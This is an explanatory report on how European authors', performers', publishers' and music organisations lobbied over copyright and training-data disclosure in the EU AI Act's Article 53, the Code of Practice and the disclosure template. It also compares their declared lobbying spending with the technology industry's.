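# Creative-sector lobbying on copyright and training-data transparency in the EU AI Act, 2023–2025

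## The organisations, the law they started from and their declared spending

Between 2023 and 2025, organisations representing European authors, performers, publishers, record companies and film producers lobbied the European Union over the works that companies use to build artificial intelligence. Developers train language models and image and music generators on enormous collections of existing text, pictures and recordings. They copy much of this material from the web, and much of it is under copyright. The organisations wanted developers to disclose which works they had used, ask permission and pay. "Rightsholders" is the usual collective word for the people and companies who own copyright or the related rights of performers and producers, and for the bodies that represent them.

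The organisations' main target was the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024. Article 53 gave developers duties on copyright and disclosure. Many rightsholders thought the European Commission then applied the article far too weakly. In July 2025, forty organisations signed a protest, which the European Writers’ Council published as *A betrayal of the EU AI Act’s objectives* (2025).

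### The text and data mining exception

To train an AI model, a developer first downloads works into a dataset. Under EU law, each download is a reproduction, which only the rightsholder may authorise unless an exception applies. The relevant exception dates from 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT made generative AI a political subject.

The 2019 Copyright Directive defines text and data mining (TDM) as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine for scientific research, and rightsholders cannot opt out of it. Article 4 covers everyone else, including commercial companies. It lets them copy works they can lawfully access and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires, and it does not provide for payment. Rightsholders can opt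 out under Article 4(3) by expressly reserving the right to mine their work. Mining that work then requires a licence or another exception.

Under the Directive, a reservation for online material must take an appropriate form, such as machine-readable means. Many publishers use robots.txt, a small text file on a website that lists which automated crawlers should avoid which pages. A newspaper that wants to keep out OpenAI's training crawler adds two lines naming it. The file works only if the crawler's operator reads and obeys it, because it cannot block access itself. Other rightsholders put the reservation in a site's terms of use or in a file's metadata, and lawyers have argued over whether ordinary prose in those terms is machine-readable.

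This way of reserving rights suits a newspaper with its own website and technical staff much better than it suits a songwriter. A robots.txt file applies to a web address rather than a work, so a songwriter cannot use it to protect her lyrics on fan pages and pirate sites she does not run. To block some crawlers and admit others, she has to know their names, including those of new crawlers. Her reservation also has no effect on datasets that have already been assembled.

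The opt-out is even harder to enforce when developers keep their training data secret. Suppose a novelist reserved her rights in 2022 and suspects that a developer ignored the reservation. She has to find out whether the developer copied her book, when, and from where, because the answers determine whether Article 4 covered the copy. That information is in the developer's files, and the model's output seldom settles the matter, since a chatbot that can summarise her plot may have learned it from reviews. Without some disclosure of training data, she cannot detect a breach of her rights.

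Screenwriters have raised a more basic objection. A speaker for the Federation of Screenwriters in Europe (FSE) cited the 2016 Soulier and Doke judgment in an address that senariografoi.gr published as *The FSE at the European Parliament in a meeting on AI*. In that judgment, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a French scheme that let a collecting society license out-of-print books for digital use unless the author objected in time. The speaker drew from it the principle, found in the Berne Convention on copyright, that authors need not complete formalities to exercise their rights. By that reasoning, any opt-out is suspect. But no exception in EU law covered the French scheme, whereas the EU's own legislators wrote Article 4. To remove the opt-out, authors would need either a new law or a court ruling that Article 4 conflicts with higher law.

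### The AI Act and the bodies that shaped it

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts EU law and proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, each amend the draft and must then agree on one text. They usually do so in trilogues, closed negotiations that include the Commission. The Act's copyright provisions concern general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, its term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

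The AI Office, a unit of the Commission, oversees the GPAI rules. It also organised the drafting of the Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how to comply with them, and wrote the Template, the form providers use to summarise their training content. Up to 2024, lobbyists needed votes in Parliament and allies among the national governments. After that, much depended on the AI Office's officials, so lobbyists had to shift their efforts to them.

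### Whom the organisations represent

The European Publishers Council (EPC) is a group of chairmen and chief executives from media companies with interests in news, television, books and databases, according to LobbyFacts' *European Publishers Council (EPC)*. The EPC says it has lobbied on more than 250 proposals since 1991. News Media Europe represents over 2,700 news brands, according to LobbyFacts' *News Media Europe*. The Federation of European Publishers (FEP), which covers books, learned journals and teaching materials, has 31 national associations as members, according to its *European Book Publishing Statistics 2024*.

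Authors' societies are collective management organisations, which license works and collect royalties for many rightsholders at once. GESAC unites 32 of the largest in the EU, Norway, Switzerland and Iceland; they act for more than 1.2 million authors and other owners of authors' rights, and for music publishers, according to LobbyFacts' *Groupement Européen des Sociétés d'Auteurs et Compositeurs*. CISAC is the equivalent worldwide confederation. France's SACEM, which belongs to both, has over 200,000 members, according to LobbyFacts' *Société des Auteurs, Compositeurs et Editeurs de Musique (SACEM)*.

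IFPI's European office coordinates the recorded-music industry's lobbying of the EU. IMPALA represents independent music companies, and its *Levelling the playing field for independent music companies and their artists* lists joining #StayTrueToTheAct, a 2025 campaign on the AI Act, as a milestone. ICMP represents music publishers, which hold rights in compositions, while record companies hold rights in recordings. Universal Music Group is both a publisher and a record company and works through both kinds of association, according to LobbyFacts' *Universal Music Group NV*.

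Other groups represent creators and have no company members. The European Writers' Council (EWC) represents 52 writers' organisations and 250,000 authors. Since 2015 it has lobbied alongside ECSA's composers and songwriters, FERA's film directors and the FSE, an alliance the EWC describes in *The Authors' Group*. FIA is the actors' federation. FIM, the federation of musicians' unions, has members in about 65 countries, according to an EWC profile.

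Film and television producers lobby through bodies such as FIAPF, a federation of national film producers' associations, and CEPI, which represents independent production companies. A producer normally obtains the rights of writers, directors and actors by contract so that it can sell the finished film as a single work.

These organisations disagree over who signs a licence with an AI developer and who keeps the money. A company with a big catalogue can negotiate alone, as the German press group Axel Springer did with OpenAI in 2023. It wants the law to give it a firm exclusive right and enough information to name a price. An authors' society would rather the developer take one licence for a whole repertoire and the society divide the proceeds. That helps authors too obscure for any developer to approach, though they lose some individual say. The writers put individual consent first. The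 European Writers' Council, in its *EWC-Statement on the occasion of the Stakeholder Roundtable* (2026), asks that AI licensing be voluntary for the author. That demand affects publishers and collecting societies as much as technology companies, since a publisher with a broadly worded old contract might otherwise license a novel without asking the novelist.

These disputes are older than generative AI. Early on, the Authors' Group worked on what became Chapter 3 of the Copyright Directive's title on the copyright marketplace, which gives authors and performers rights to fair pay and information from the companies that exploit their work. In February 2022 GESAC met an adviser to Commissioner Thierry Breton to discuss topics including buy-outs, which are contracts that pay a creator once and leave later income to the buyer. The allies of 2023 therefore included people who had been on opposite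 sides of the same contracts. They could all demand disclosure from AI developers because none of them had to give anything up for it.

### What the Transparency Register measures

The lobbying spending figures come from the EU's Transparency Register, a public database of organisations that try to influence EU policy. The register is based on a 2021 agreement between Parliament, Council and Commission, which the European Court of Auditors notes is not an enforceable legislative act. Registration is voluntary, but commissioners and their private offices meet only registered lobbyists.

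Under the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines*, companies and associations must estimate their lobbying costs for the last financial year with closed accounts. They add up the costs of staff, a share of the office, campaigns, travel, consultants and part of the fees they pay to associations that lobby. They then pick a bracket from a grid reproduced with the 2021 agreement on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. The brackets are €100,000 wide between €100,000 and €1 million, and wider above that. They also declare staff time in steps. GESAC declares three people at 75 per cent of full time, or 2.25 full-time equivalents, and Universal declares six at 25 per cent, or 1.5.

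Registrants are responsible for the accuracy of their entries. A secretariat screens applications and can ask registrants how they calculated their figures, but LobbyFacts, a website that republishes the register's data and keeps old entries, warns that the data has not necessarily been verified.

A more serious limit is that the amounts cover all lobbying of the EU, so nobody can tell from them what an organisation spent on the AI Act. News Media Europe's list of targets runs from copyright to taxation and newsprint. The musicians' federation names both the AI Act and the rules on trade in endangered species, according to LobbyFacts' *International Federation of Musicians (FIM)*.

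Registrants that do not represent commercial interests declare their total budget instead of their lobbying costs. They also give their main sources of funding and name any contributor who supplies more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of the budget. An organisation qualifies if its own main purpose is non-commercial, or if at least half its members work mainly in non-commercial fields, provided that it chiefly serves the public interest. A non-profit association that defends the interests of profit-making members counts as commercial.

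Authors' groups are hard to place under these definitions. A writers' association makes no profit, but it defends its members' income, and the *Guidelines* place professional associations and trade unions among the registrants that normally declare costs. FIM is registered as a non-governmental organisation, but that category is only descriptive. It still declares costs because it separately states that it promotes its members' interests. It is unclear whether ECSA, the EWC, FERA or FIA has registered as non-commercial. Receiving public money does not settle the question, because every registrant must declare EU grants towards its running costs. ECSA, for example, acknowledges an EU grant for 2025–2028 in the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance's *Activity report 2025* (2026).

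### The declared figures

The table lists seven organisations. The last is a small Austrian authors' society, whose entry comes from LobbyFacts' *AKM eingetragene Genossenschaft mit beschränkter Haftung (AKM)*.

| Organisation | Financial year | Declared EU lobbying costs | Full-time-equivalent lobbyists | High-level Commission meetings since late 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GESAC | 2023 | €600,000–699,999 | 2.25 | 49 |
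| European Publishers Council | 2019 | €400,000–499,999 | 2.5 | 42 (to September 2021) |
| News Media Europe | 2023 | €300,000–399,999 | 3 | 22 |
| Universal Music Group | 2023 | €200,000–299,999 | 1.5 | 36 |
| SACEM | 2022 | €100,000–199,999 | 1.25 | 17 |
| FIM | 2022 | €25,000–49,999 | 0.5 | 4 |
| AKM | 2023 | €25,000–49,999 | 0.75 | 0 |

Web searches found no cost figures for IFPI, FEP, IMPALA, ECSA or the EWC, and the table also omits ICMP, CISAC, FERA, FSE, FIA and the film producers' bodies. These organisations may still have declared spending. The European Writers' Council's *Who we are*, for example, gives the EWC's register number.

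The meeting counts should be read with even more caution than the spending figures. They cover only meetings with commissioners, their private offices and directors-general, and they contain duplicates. GESAC's 49 include two meetings with Commissioner Mariya Gabriel that are each listed twice, under two of her portfolios. Most of the meetings also concerned earlier disputes, chiefly the one over the Copyright Directive. Of the 128 meetings listed for GESAC, News Media Europe, Universal, SACEM and FIM, only three have artificial intelligence as a stated subject. Universal discussed the AI Act and copyright with an adviser to Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, on 12 May 2023. News Media Europe had the other two meetings, with the private office of Vice-President Věra Jourová, in November 2023 and April 2024. GESAC's last listed meeting was in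 February 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

GESAC may have lobbied on the AI Act in meetings that these lists do not cover. Until December 2024 the Commission did not routinely publish meetings with lower-ranking officials, and the lists leave out members of Parliament. Kergueno (2026), in *Who really has the EU's ear?*, an analysis for Transparency International EU, reports that more than 1,400 Commission officials now have to publish their meetings with lobbyists. After the rule changed, the Commission logged 27,523 meetings in under a year and a half, more than in the whole of the previous five-year term. Meeting counts from 2023 and 2025 are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same organisation.

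Total declared spending can only be given as a range. For 2023, GESAC, News Media Europe, Universal and AKM together declared between €1,125,000 and €1,449,996, the sums of their lower and upper limits. Each organisation added to the total widens the range.

Even the lower figure can overstate what a group of organisations spent. For example, if a national society pays its European federation €100,000 a year and the federation devotes 60 per cent of its work to lobbying, the society declares €60,000 of its fee as a lobbying cost under the *Guidelines*. The federation spends that same €60,000 on lobbyists' salaries and declares it again. Adding the two entries gives €120,000 for €60,000 of lobbying. The register openly allows this double counting to avoid underestimates. It can arise between SACEM and GESAC, and between Universal and IFPI.

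### Comparison with the technology companies

The digital industry, on the other side of the argument, had far more money. Digital companies and their associations declared €113 million of EU lobbying in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, a rise of 33.6 per cent, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation is at an all-time high* (2025). The figure was €97 million in 2021. The totals come from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two campaign groups that also run LobbyFacts.

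The seven organisations in the table declared at most €2.2 million between them, about a fiftieth of the technology industry's 2023 total. Rightsholders present themselves as underdogs, and this ratio overstates their disadvantage because the two sums are measured differently. The technology figure is meant to cover a whole industry, whereas the table has seven entries from three different financial years and omits the record industry's main lobby. The campaign groups behind the technology figure also had to convert spending brackets into single amounts. *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure* calls their method a conservative calculation, while the €2.2 million is the highest sum the brackets permit. The years may not match either, since registrants declare their last closed accounts and a total compiled in October 2025 probably reflects mostly 2024 spending. Both sums also include lobbying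 on other subjects, from consumer law to telecommunications for the technology industry and from tax to air travel with instruments for the rightsholders.

A large gap very probably remains after these corrections. If each of the ten associations missing from the table, leaving aside the film producers, had declared as much as GESAC, the rightsholders' total would still be only about €9 million. A count as broad as the one for technology would also include individual media groups, broadcasters, film studios and dozens of national societies, but nobody has published one for the AI Act years.

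Money is a poor guide to access. During the fight over the Copyright Directive, FEP had 27 recorded Commission meetings and GESAC had 25, according to Copyright Evidence's *Corporate Europe Observatory (2018)*, a summary of research by the same campaign group. IFPI was also among the most frequent visitors. The only technology names on the list of the busiest lobbyists were Google, in seventh place, and the trade association DigitalEurope, in eighteenth. When the AI Act came up, the rightsholders already knew many of the people they needed to meet.

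## From the first appeals to Article 53 of the AI Act, 2023–2024

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no rules on copyright in training data. On 9 February 2023, six federations of composers, writers, film directors, screenwriters, actors and musicians appealed to lawmakers in ECSA's *Joint statement from authors’ and performers’ organisations on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They complained that AI applications were being trained on their members' works without consent. They called for consent and transparency in general terms, but their specific requests concerned labelling. Article 52 of the draft required people who generate or manipulate images, sound or video with AI to disclose it, and the Council had added an exception for evidently creative, satirical, artistic or fictional works. The federations wanted this exception removed, which would have covered the films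 and games their own members work on. They also wanted any deepfake in such a work to require the consent of the person imitated.

In April 2023, 42 German associations and trade unions called for the Act to regulate generative AI across the whole product cycle, and especially the providers of foundation models (now called GPAI models in the Act). The groups represented more than 140,000 authors and performers, as Foo reported for Reuters. Article 53 does not include their other two demands, which were to make providers liable for everything their models generate and to bar companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta from running central platforms that distribute digital content.

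### Parliament's late addition

Parliament wrote its first copyright clause in the same month. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that members had drawn it up within the previous two weeks (*EU proposes new copyright rules for generative AI*, 2023). Some committee members had first proposed a complete ban on training generative models with copyrighted material, but gave that up in exchange for a disclosure rule.

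An early leaked version required providers of generative models to publish a summary of their use of copyrighted training data. The text that Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees agreed on 11 May required this summary to be "sufficiently detailed". The clause was numbered Article 28b(4)(c), according to Inside Privacy (2023), a law firm's blog. The full Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The clause did not define how much detail was sufficient or require providers to get permission for training.

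### Two lines of demand

After the trilogue began, twelve European and international bodies representing publishers, producers and authors' societies signed IFPI's *European creators and right holders call for meaningful transparency obligations on AI* (19 July 2023). The signatories included GESAC, IFPI, the European Publishers Council and the Federation of European Publishers. They called Parliament's clause a first step and asked that developers and deployers keep detailed records, from the start of development, of the protected works they used and the basis on which they had accessed them, and open those records to rightsholders. They wanted the duty to apply to any system available in the EU, or whose output people use there, wherever the training took place. Otherwise a company could train a model in a country with looser law and bring it to Europe, which the signatories called "AI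 laundering".

They also asked for a presumption that a developer had used the data in question if it had failed to keep detailed records. Normally a rightsholder who sues has to prove the copying, but under this presumption a developer sued by a novelist would have to show that it had not trained on her book. Without such a rule, a developer's records can mainly help the rightsholders who sue it, so its safest course is to keep none. A company could have avoided the 2023 version of the presumption by keeping detailed records.

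Authors' and performers' groups prioritised consent. On 26 September, thirteen organisations, now including groups representing journalists, literary translators and voice actors, issued the *Authors’, Performers’ and Other Creative Workers’ Organisations Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (European Federation of Journalists, 2023). They wanted creators to be able to authorise or refuse the use of their work for training, and to negotiate the purpose, duration and price of that use. They wanted the same control over personal data, which matters to actors because copyright does not protect a voice as such. They argued that lawmakers had permitted text and data mining for research and trend analysis, and that the law needed updating now that companies used mining to generate competing content.

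The same thirteen went further on 23 November, in the European Writers' Council's *For an innovation and creator friendly AI Act* (2023). They wrote that deployers of generative AI should prove that its training had complied with copyright and data protection law. This is a heavier burden than the presumption of use, which settles only whether a developer used a work. Proof of lawful training would also have to show that the developer had the right to use it.

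Unlike the twelve bodies, they asked that the Act not mention Article 4 of the Copyright Directive, which allows text and data mining unless rightsholders opt out. They argued that this mechanism had yet to prove legitimate or effective, and that referring to it would imply that training on their work was lawful unless they objected. The collecting societies were less hostile to the idea of opting out. In an open letter that July, CISAC (2023) objected to mining exceptions that lacked an effective opt-out.

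### The argument over an itemised list

In *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act*, published by Wolters Kluwer in May 2023, the copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais argued that developers cannot tell which works they would have to disclose as copyrighted. The threshold of originality is low, so copyright may protect forum posts and holiday photographs in a web crawl as well as novels. Authors do not have to register their works, so no complete register exists. Ownership can differ from country to country, and the data that identify owners are poor. Quintais concluded that nobody could comply if Parliament meant to require an itemised list naming the rightsholders. He blamed a last-minute amendment made without an impact assessment. He suggested helping rightsholders get access to datasets, or requiring providers only to make a good-faith or best effort to document how they deal with copyrighted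 material.

Creative Commons, which publishes standard licences for sharing work, and COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, also opposed itemised lists. The *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act*, which Creative Commons published on 23 October 2023, supported transparency about all training data, copyrighted or not. The two groups considered a list of every item impractical, and unnecessary for checking opt-outs. They wanted lighter duties for small, non-commercial and open-source developers, and defended the mining exceptions. COMMUNIA proposed that developers publish a list of the websites and other sources they had copied from, and the machine-readable opt-out signals they had obeyed.

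In October 2023, seventy French organisations set out rightsholders' position in a letter to Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne, which CEPIC published in English as *Let's build a world-class AI that respects literary and artistic property rights* (2023). They demanded a detailed list of works and their sources, and wrote that developers could easily keep training information and give access to sources.

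A developer could publish a log of downloads without working out who owns anything. A crawler can record the address and date of each page it copies, and a rightsholder such as a newspaper can search the log for its own site. A list of works would still require somebody to identify them, because the log entry for a fan page, for example, does not name the songs quoted on it. But COMMUNIA's claim that item-level detail is unnecessary overlooks works that appear on sites the rightsholder does not run.

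Pirated books are an easier case because, if a developer had to name a pirate library among its sources, the disclosure itself would be strong evidence of unlawful access. On 19 October the European Writers' Council, the Federation of European Publishers and the booksellers' federation protested that developers had illegally used millions of books, according to Akin Gump's *Writers Plead for Transparency Obligations on Generative AI* (2023).

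### What the governments wanted

Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2023, proposed a compromise on copyright. Paul Keller, a researcher at the Institute for Information Law in Amsterdam, quoted it in Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI and copyright*. The proposal would require providers to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of all the content used for training, and information on their internal copyright policies. Providers would also have to demonstrate adequate measures to ensure that training complied with copyright law, in particular with opt-outs. Parliament's text had not included the duty to demonstrate such measures.

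France, Germany and Italy wanted to replace binding rules on foundation models with codes of conduct. A paper seen by Reuters proposed "mandatory self-regulation", with short published descriptions of each model and no sanctions at first, according to *Generative AI, Copyright, and the Latest AI Act* (2023), an article by the French law firm DDG. Bertuzzi (2024) reported for Euractiv that the three governments did not want to hold back European start-ups such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Their plan threatened that whole part of the Act, including the copyright clauses. However, Germany's and Italy's reported objections concerned the regulation of powerful models in general, not copyright.

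France objected to the disclosure of training data, and the seventy organisations criticised its reservations in October. After negotiators reached a provisional deal on 8 December, the French government argued that a public summary would expose developers' business secrets, according to COMMUNIA's *Transparency is no threat to business secrets* (2024), which cites *Le Monde*. France wanted a third party to collect rightsholders' requests and pass them to the companies. COMMUNIA replied that the summary the Act required was like a list of ingredients, which leaves the recipe secret. It added that everyone who publishes online is a rightsholder, so no intermediary could cope with the requests.

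Bertuzzi reported that France's culture ministry, which was concerned about rightsholders, opposed the economy ministry's critical position. France finally accepted the text in February 2024, but wanted its implementation to balance transparency with the protection of trade secrets.

### The final text

Article 53(1)(c) requires every provider of a GPAI model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the policy must in particular identify and respect opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive, including through state-of-the-art technologies. This is weaker than the Spanish proposal, which would have required providers to demonstrate adequate measures. Point (c) does not require providers to publish anything about their policy.

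On its face the clause adds little because, as *A first look at the copyright relevant parts* (Keller, 2023) observed, companies operating in the EU must obey copyright law anyway. Keller thought the reference to Article 4(3) mattered more. It shows that the legislator regards the mining exception as covering AI training, which he said should end the dispute. A court could still read the Directive differently, but the thirteen creators' organisations had asked lawmakers to leave this reference out, and its inclusion was probably their most consequential defeat.

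Article 53(1)(d) requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, using a template from the AI Office. Parliament's version had covered only copyrighted data, but the final version covers all content, so providers do not have to sort protected works from unprotected ones. Providers of open-source models must comply with both this duty and the copyright-policy duty in Article 53(1)(c), although most are exempt from the Act's separate documentation duties. That documentation also covers training data, but it goes to the AI Office and national authorities on request and in confidence, and rightsholders have no right to see it.

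Much of the meaning lies in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before an EU law's articles. They help courts interpret the articles but have less legal force, as *All AIs on the EU* (2025) explains.

Recital 105 restates the Copyright Directive's rule on opt-outs. According to The IPKat's *The EU AI Act has been published*, Recital 106 applies the copyright-policy requirement to any provider that places a model on the EU market, "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which it did the copying. Copyright is territorial, so EU law does not ordinarily govern copying done outside the EU. The recital is meant to get round this by making compliance a condition of selling the model in Europe. But Article 53 does not mention training abroad, and Keller doubted whether the requirement would prove legally feasible or effective.

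Under Recital 107, the summary should help copyright holders and others exercise and enforce their rights, but it should also take account of trade secrets and be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", in the copy published by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. A provider can list its main data collections and describe its other sources in a narrative. Such a summary may well be useless to a novelist who wants to know whether a developer copied her book, unless the book is in a named collection whose contents she can check. The December 2023 draft that Keller quoted had "comprehensive" without "generally", so someone softened the wording in the last months of editing, when France was pressing for secrecy, but it is unclear who. Margoni and King (2026) argue that transparency and secrecy limit each other under the Act and that neither automatically prevails,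 which leaves whoever applies the text to balance them.

Under *Recital 108* of the AI Act, the AI Office checks whether a provider has a copyright policy and has published a summary of its training data, but does not verify the data or assess it work by work for copyright compliance. A rightsholder who suspects infringement still has to enforce their rights under ordinary copyright law.

| Demand in 2023 | Who made it | Result in the Act |
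|---|---|---|
| Binding duties instead of self-regulation | Authors' and performers' groups | Met: Article 53 binds all GPAI providers |
| Public disclosure of training content | Both groups | Partly met: a summary, mainly of large collections |
| Detailed records open to rightsholders | Twelve publishers', producers' and authors'-society bodies | Not met: detailed documentation goes only to authorities |
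| Itemised list of works and sources | Seventy French organisations | Not met |
| Application wherever training took place | Twelve bodies | Partly met: in Recital 106 but not in Article 53 |
| Presumption of use where records are missing | Twelve bodies | Not met |
| Proof of lawful training | Authors' and performers' groups | Not met: a policy suffices |
| Consent before training | Mainly authors' and performers' groups | Not met: the opt-out system remains |
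| No mention of Article 4 of the Copyright Directive | Authors' and performers' groups | Not met |
| Labelling without a broad exception for creative works | Authors' and performers' groups | Partly met: such works carry a lighter duty |

### The push for adoption

Rightsholders defended the deal even though it left out most of what they had asked for. On 1 February 2024, the day before the member states' ambassadors voted, more than 200 organisations used IFPI's *EU AI Act Joint statement from European creators and rightsholders* (2024) to urge governments to approve it. They called the obligations "light-touch" and "a minimum basis to build on". Supporting the deal made sense because the alternative on offer was a code of conduct. The ambassadors approved the text unanimously.

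After Parliament's vote on 13 March, 21 organisations thanked its members for the "first tools" to enforce their rights, in a statement published by APA, an Italian producers' association. They asked for a formal and direct role in drafting the template. They also read more into the text than it contained, describing the coming summary as one "of the works used for training" when Article 53 refers to "content" and Recital 107 to data collections.

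### How far lobbying explains the result

GESAC's general manager writes in its *Annual Report 2024* (2024) that the group, alongside other organisations, was "instrumental in informing policy that shaped the EU AI Act". The report describes regular exchanges with Commission officials and members of Parliament, and meetings in 2024 to keep the final wording in line with the political agreement. It is a lobby's account of its own work, written for its members. Bertuzzi reported that negotiators had locked the operative articles by 2024, so any influence on Article 53 itself must date from 2023.

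The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is a better explanation than creative-sector lobbying for why the Act has rules on general-purpose models at all. Lawmakers had already worked on the draft for well over a year by then, and Parliament had its copyright clause about five months later. Some members also had strong views of their own. They first considered a ban on copyrighted training material, which went beyond anything in the joint statements, although private lobbying could have prompted it.

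Open-culture groups also have a claim to have influenced the text. COMMUNIA wrote in December 2023 that lawmakers had "listened to our calls" to cover all training data. Where COMMUNIA and the rightsholders disagreed, the text mostly matches COMMUNIA's position. It requires a summary of sources rather than an itemised list, and it accepts the opt-out system. But COMMUNIA too was one of several groups trying to influence the text, and the Spanish presidency had already proposed the opt-out duty when COMMUNIA published its own version in November 2023.

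The rightsholders' influence is easiest to see in Recital 106, which applies the Act's copyright obligation wherever training takes place. The twelve bodies had asked for this in July 2023, while COMMUNIA had legal concerns about it. But European AI developers also had an interest in the rule, since its stated purpose is to stop foreign competitors from gaining an advantage through lower copyright standards.

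Lobbying may also have helped the clauses survive. French organisations pressed their government in October and November, and the culture ministry took their side. But the deciding change came in Berlin, where the digital minister, Volker Wissing, isolated among his coalition partners, dropped his reservations. By Bertuzzi's account this happened earlier in the week of the ambassadors' vote, so the letter from the 200 organisations probably came too late to affect his decision. Rightsholders very likely helped to make copyright part of the new rules on AI models, but they had much less say over what those rules required.

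## The Code of Practice and the disclosure template, 2024–2025

Article 53 left the details of the copyright policy to the voluntary Code of Practice and the details of the training summary to the mandatory Template. A provider that signs the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance. Independent experts appointed by the AI Office chaired four working groups and drafted the Code, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). Two law professors, Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, led the work on copyright. The AI Office wrote the Template.

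This arrangement gave developers an advantage in the talks, because the Code would achieve little unless they signed it. Rightsholders, who would not be signing it, could try to persuade the chairs or appeal to national governments, whose representatives on the AI Board would help assess whether the Code was adequate.

### What the rightsholders submitted

The AI Office's first consultation ran from July to September 2024 and drew more than 430 responses. In late October, GESAC and 23 other organisations wrote jointly to EU policymakers asking for robust implementation of the Act. Rightsholders also drafted a model disclosure template and a separate model for copyright compliance, and presented both to the AI Office and the Commission's copyright unit.

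A French proposal from that December shows how much detail the Template might have required. Bensamoun, Ferreira and Pascal (2024), in *Report Task Force on the implementation of the European regulation*, advised France's culture minister that providers should disclose the web addresses they had harvested and the date of each harvest. A newspaper could then check whether a crawler had copied its pages before or after the newspaper opted out. Like COMMUNIA, the task force compared the summary to a list of ingredients, but it wanted much more detail. It argued that the word "summary" allowed providers to leave out their techniques but not the content they had used.

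### The copyright chapter in four versions

The chairs published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, and the final Code followed on 10 July 2025. The table compares the European Commission's copy of the first draft, the Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), Peukert and Castets-Renard's (2025) text in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and the Commission's final chapter. Some of the early commitments exempted small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs).

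| Subject | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful access | Ensure it | Make reasonable efforts to ensure it | Do not circumvent paywalls and similar barriers | As in March |
| Pirate sites | Take reasonable measures to avoid them | Take reasonable measures to avoid widely known ones | Make reasonable efforts to avoid officially recognised ones | Avoid officially recognised ones |
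| Robots.txt | Obey | Obey | Obey | Obey |
| Other opt-outs | Best efforts | Best efforts | Best efforts, for standard or agreed methods | Comply, for standard or agreed methods |
| Third-party datasets | Due diligence before a contract | Seek assurances or check samples | Try to find out whether the crawler obeyed robots.txt | No commitment |
| Infringing outputs | Reasonable measures, except for SMEs | Best efforts against overfitting | Reasonable efforts against memorisation | Proportionate technical safeguards |
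| Complaints | Encouraged, about use of works | Required except for SMEs, about use of works | Required, about breaches of the Code | As in March, with a duty to act on them |
| Summary of copyright policy | Not mentioned | Publish | Encouraged to publish | Encouraged to publish |
| Crawlers and opt-out measures | Publish | Publish | Help rightsholders obtain the information | Publish and notify rightsholders of changes |

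Rightsholders objected to the second draft because it required only reasonable efforts to ensure lawful access, which is a legal condition of the mining exception, according to COMMUNIA's *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The third draft dropped this general commitment and told signatories not to bypass paywalls. That does not help a novelist whose book is on a pirate site, since such sites seldom have paywalls. The final text requires signatories to avoid pirate sites, but only those that a court or public authority in the EU or European Economic Area has recognised as persistent infringers. A pirate library that has just moved to a new address may fall outside the commitment until an authority recognises the new site.

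Rightsholders and COMMUNIA agreed that robots.txt was an unsuitable way to opt out music and film. The chair replied that signatories could fully commit only to robots.txt because no other method was in large-scale use. The final text also requires signatories to comply with other machine-readable methods, but only once a standards organisation has adopted them or rightsholders and AI providers have generally agreed on them in talks that the EU facilitates. Until then, the Code does not require signatories to honour a reservation that a songwriter puts in her recordings' metadata. Her reservation may still be valid under the Copyright Directive, so a signatory could comply with the Code and still infringe her rights.

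The rightsholders' clearest loss was over datasets that developers obtain from others. Under the second draft, developers would have asked suppliers of private datasets for assurances about copyright and checked that these were plausible. Where assurances were lacking, as with many public datasets, developers would have examined random samples. The third draft reduced this to a question about robots.txt, which rightsholders attacked as far too weak. The chairs then deleted the measure after every category of stakeholder had criticised it, according to COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Copyright law still applies to these datasets, but the code does not commit signatories to checking them.

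The early drafts' provisions on outputs addressed overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it can reproduce them. The first draft also encouraged developers to make companies that build on their models promise to prevent infringing output. AI companies objected that Article 53 requires a copyright policy only from model providers and does not cover downstream systems, according to COMMUNIA's *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024). COMMUNIA itself argued that the article concerns the works that go into a model, not its output, and feared that filters would block lawful quotation and parody. Rightsholders still did fairly well on this issue. The March draft covered only repeated infringement, but the final text commits signatories to safeguards against any output that reproduces training content in an infringing way. Signatories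 must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms, or warn users against them if the model is open-source.

The Code's complaints procedure became less useful to rightsholders during drafting. Under the second draft, an author could have complained that a developer had trained on her book without permission. Since March 2025 the text has covered only complaints about breaches of the Code itself, so she can complain that a crawler ignored her robots.txt file, but not that her book was in a dataset the developer bought. The final version does require signatories to deal with complaints diligently and within a reasonable time.

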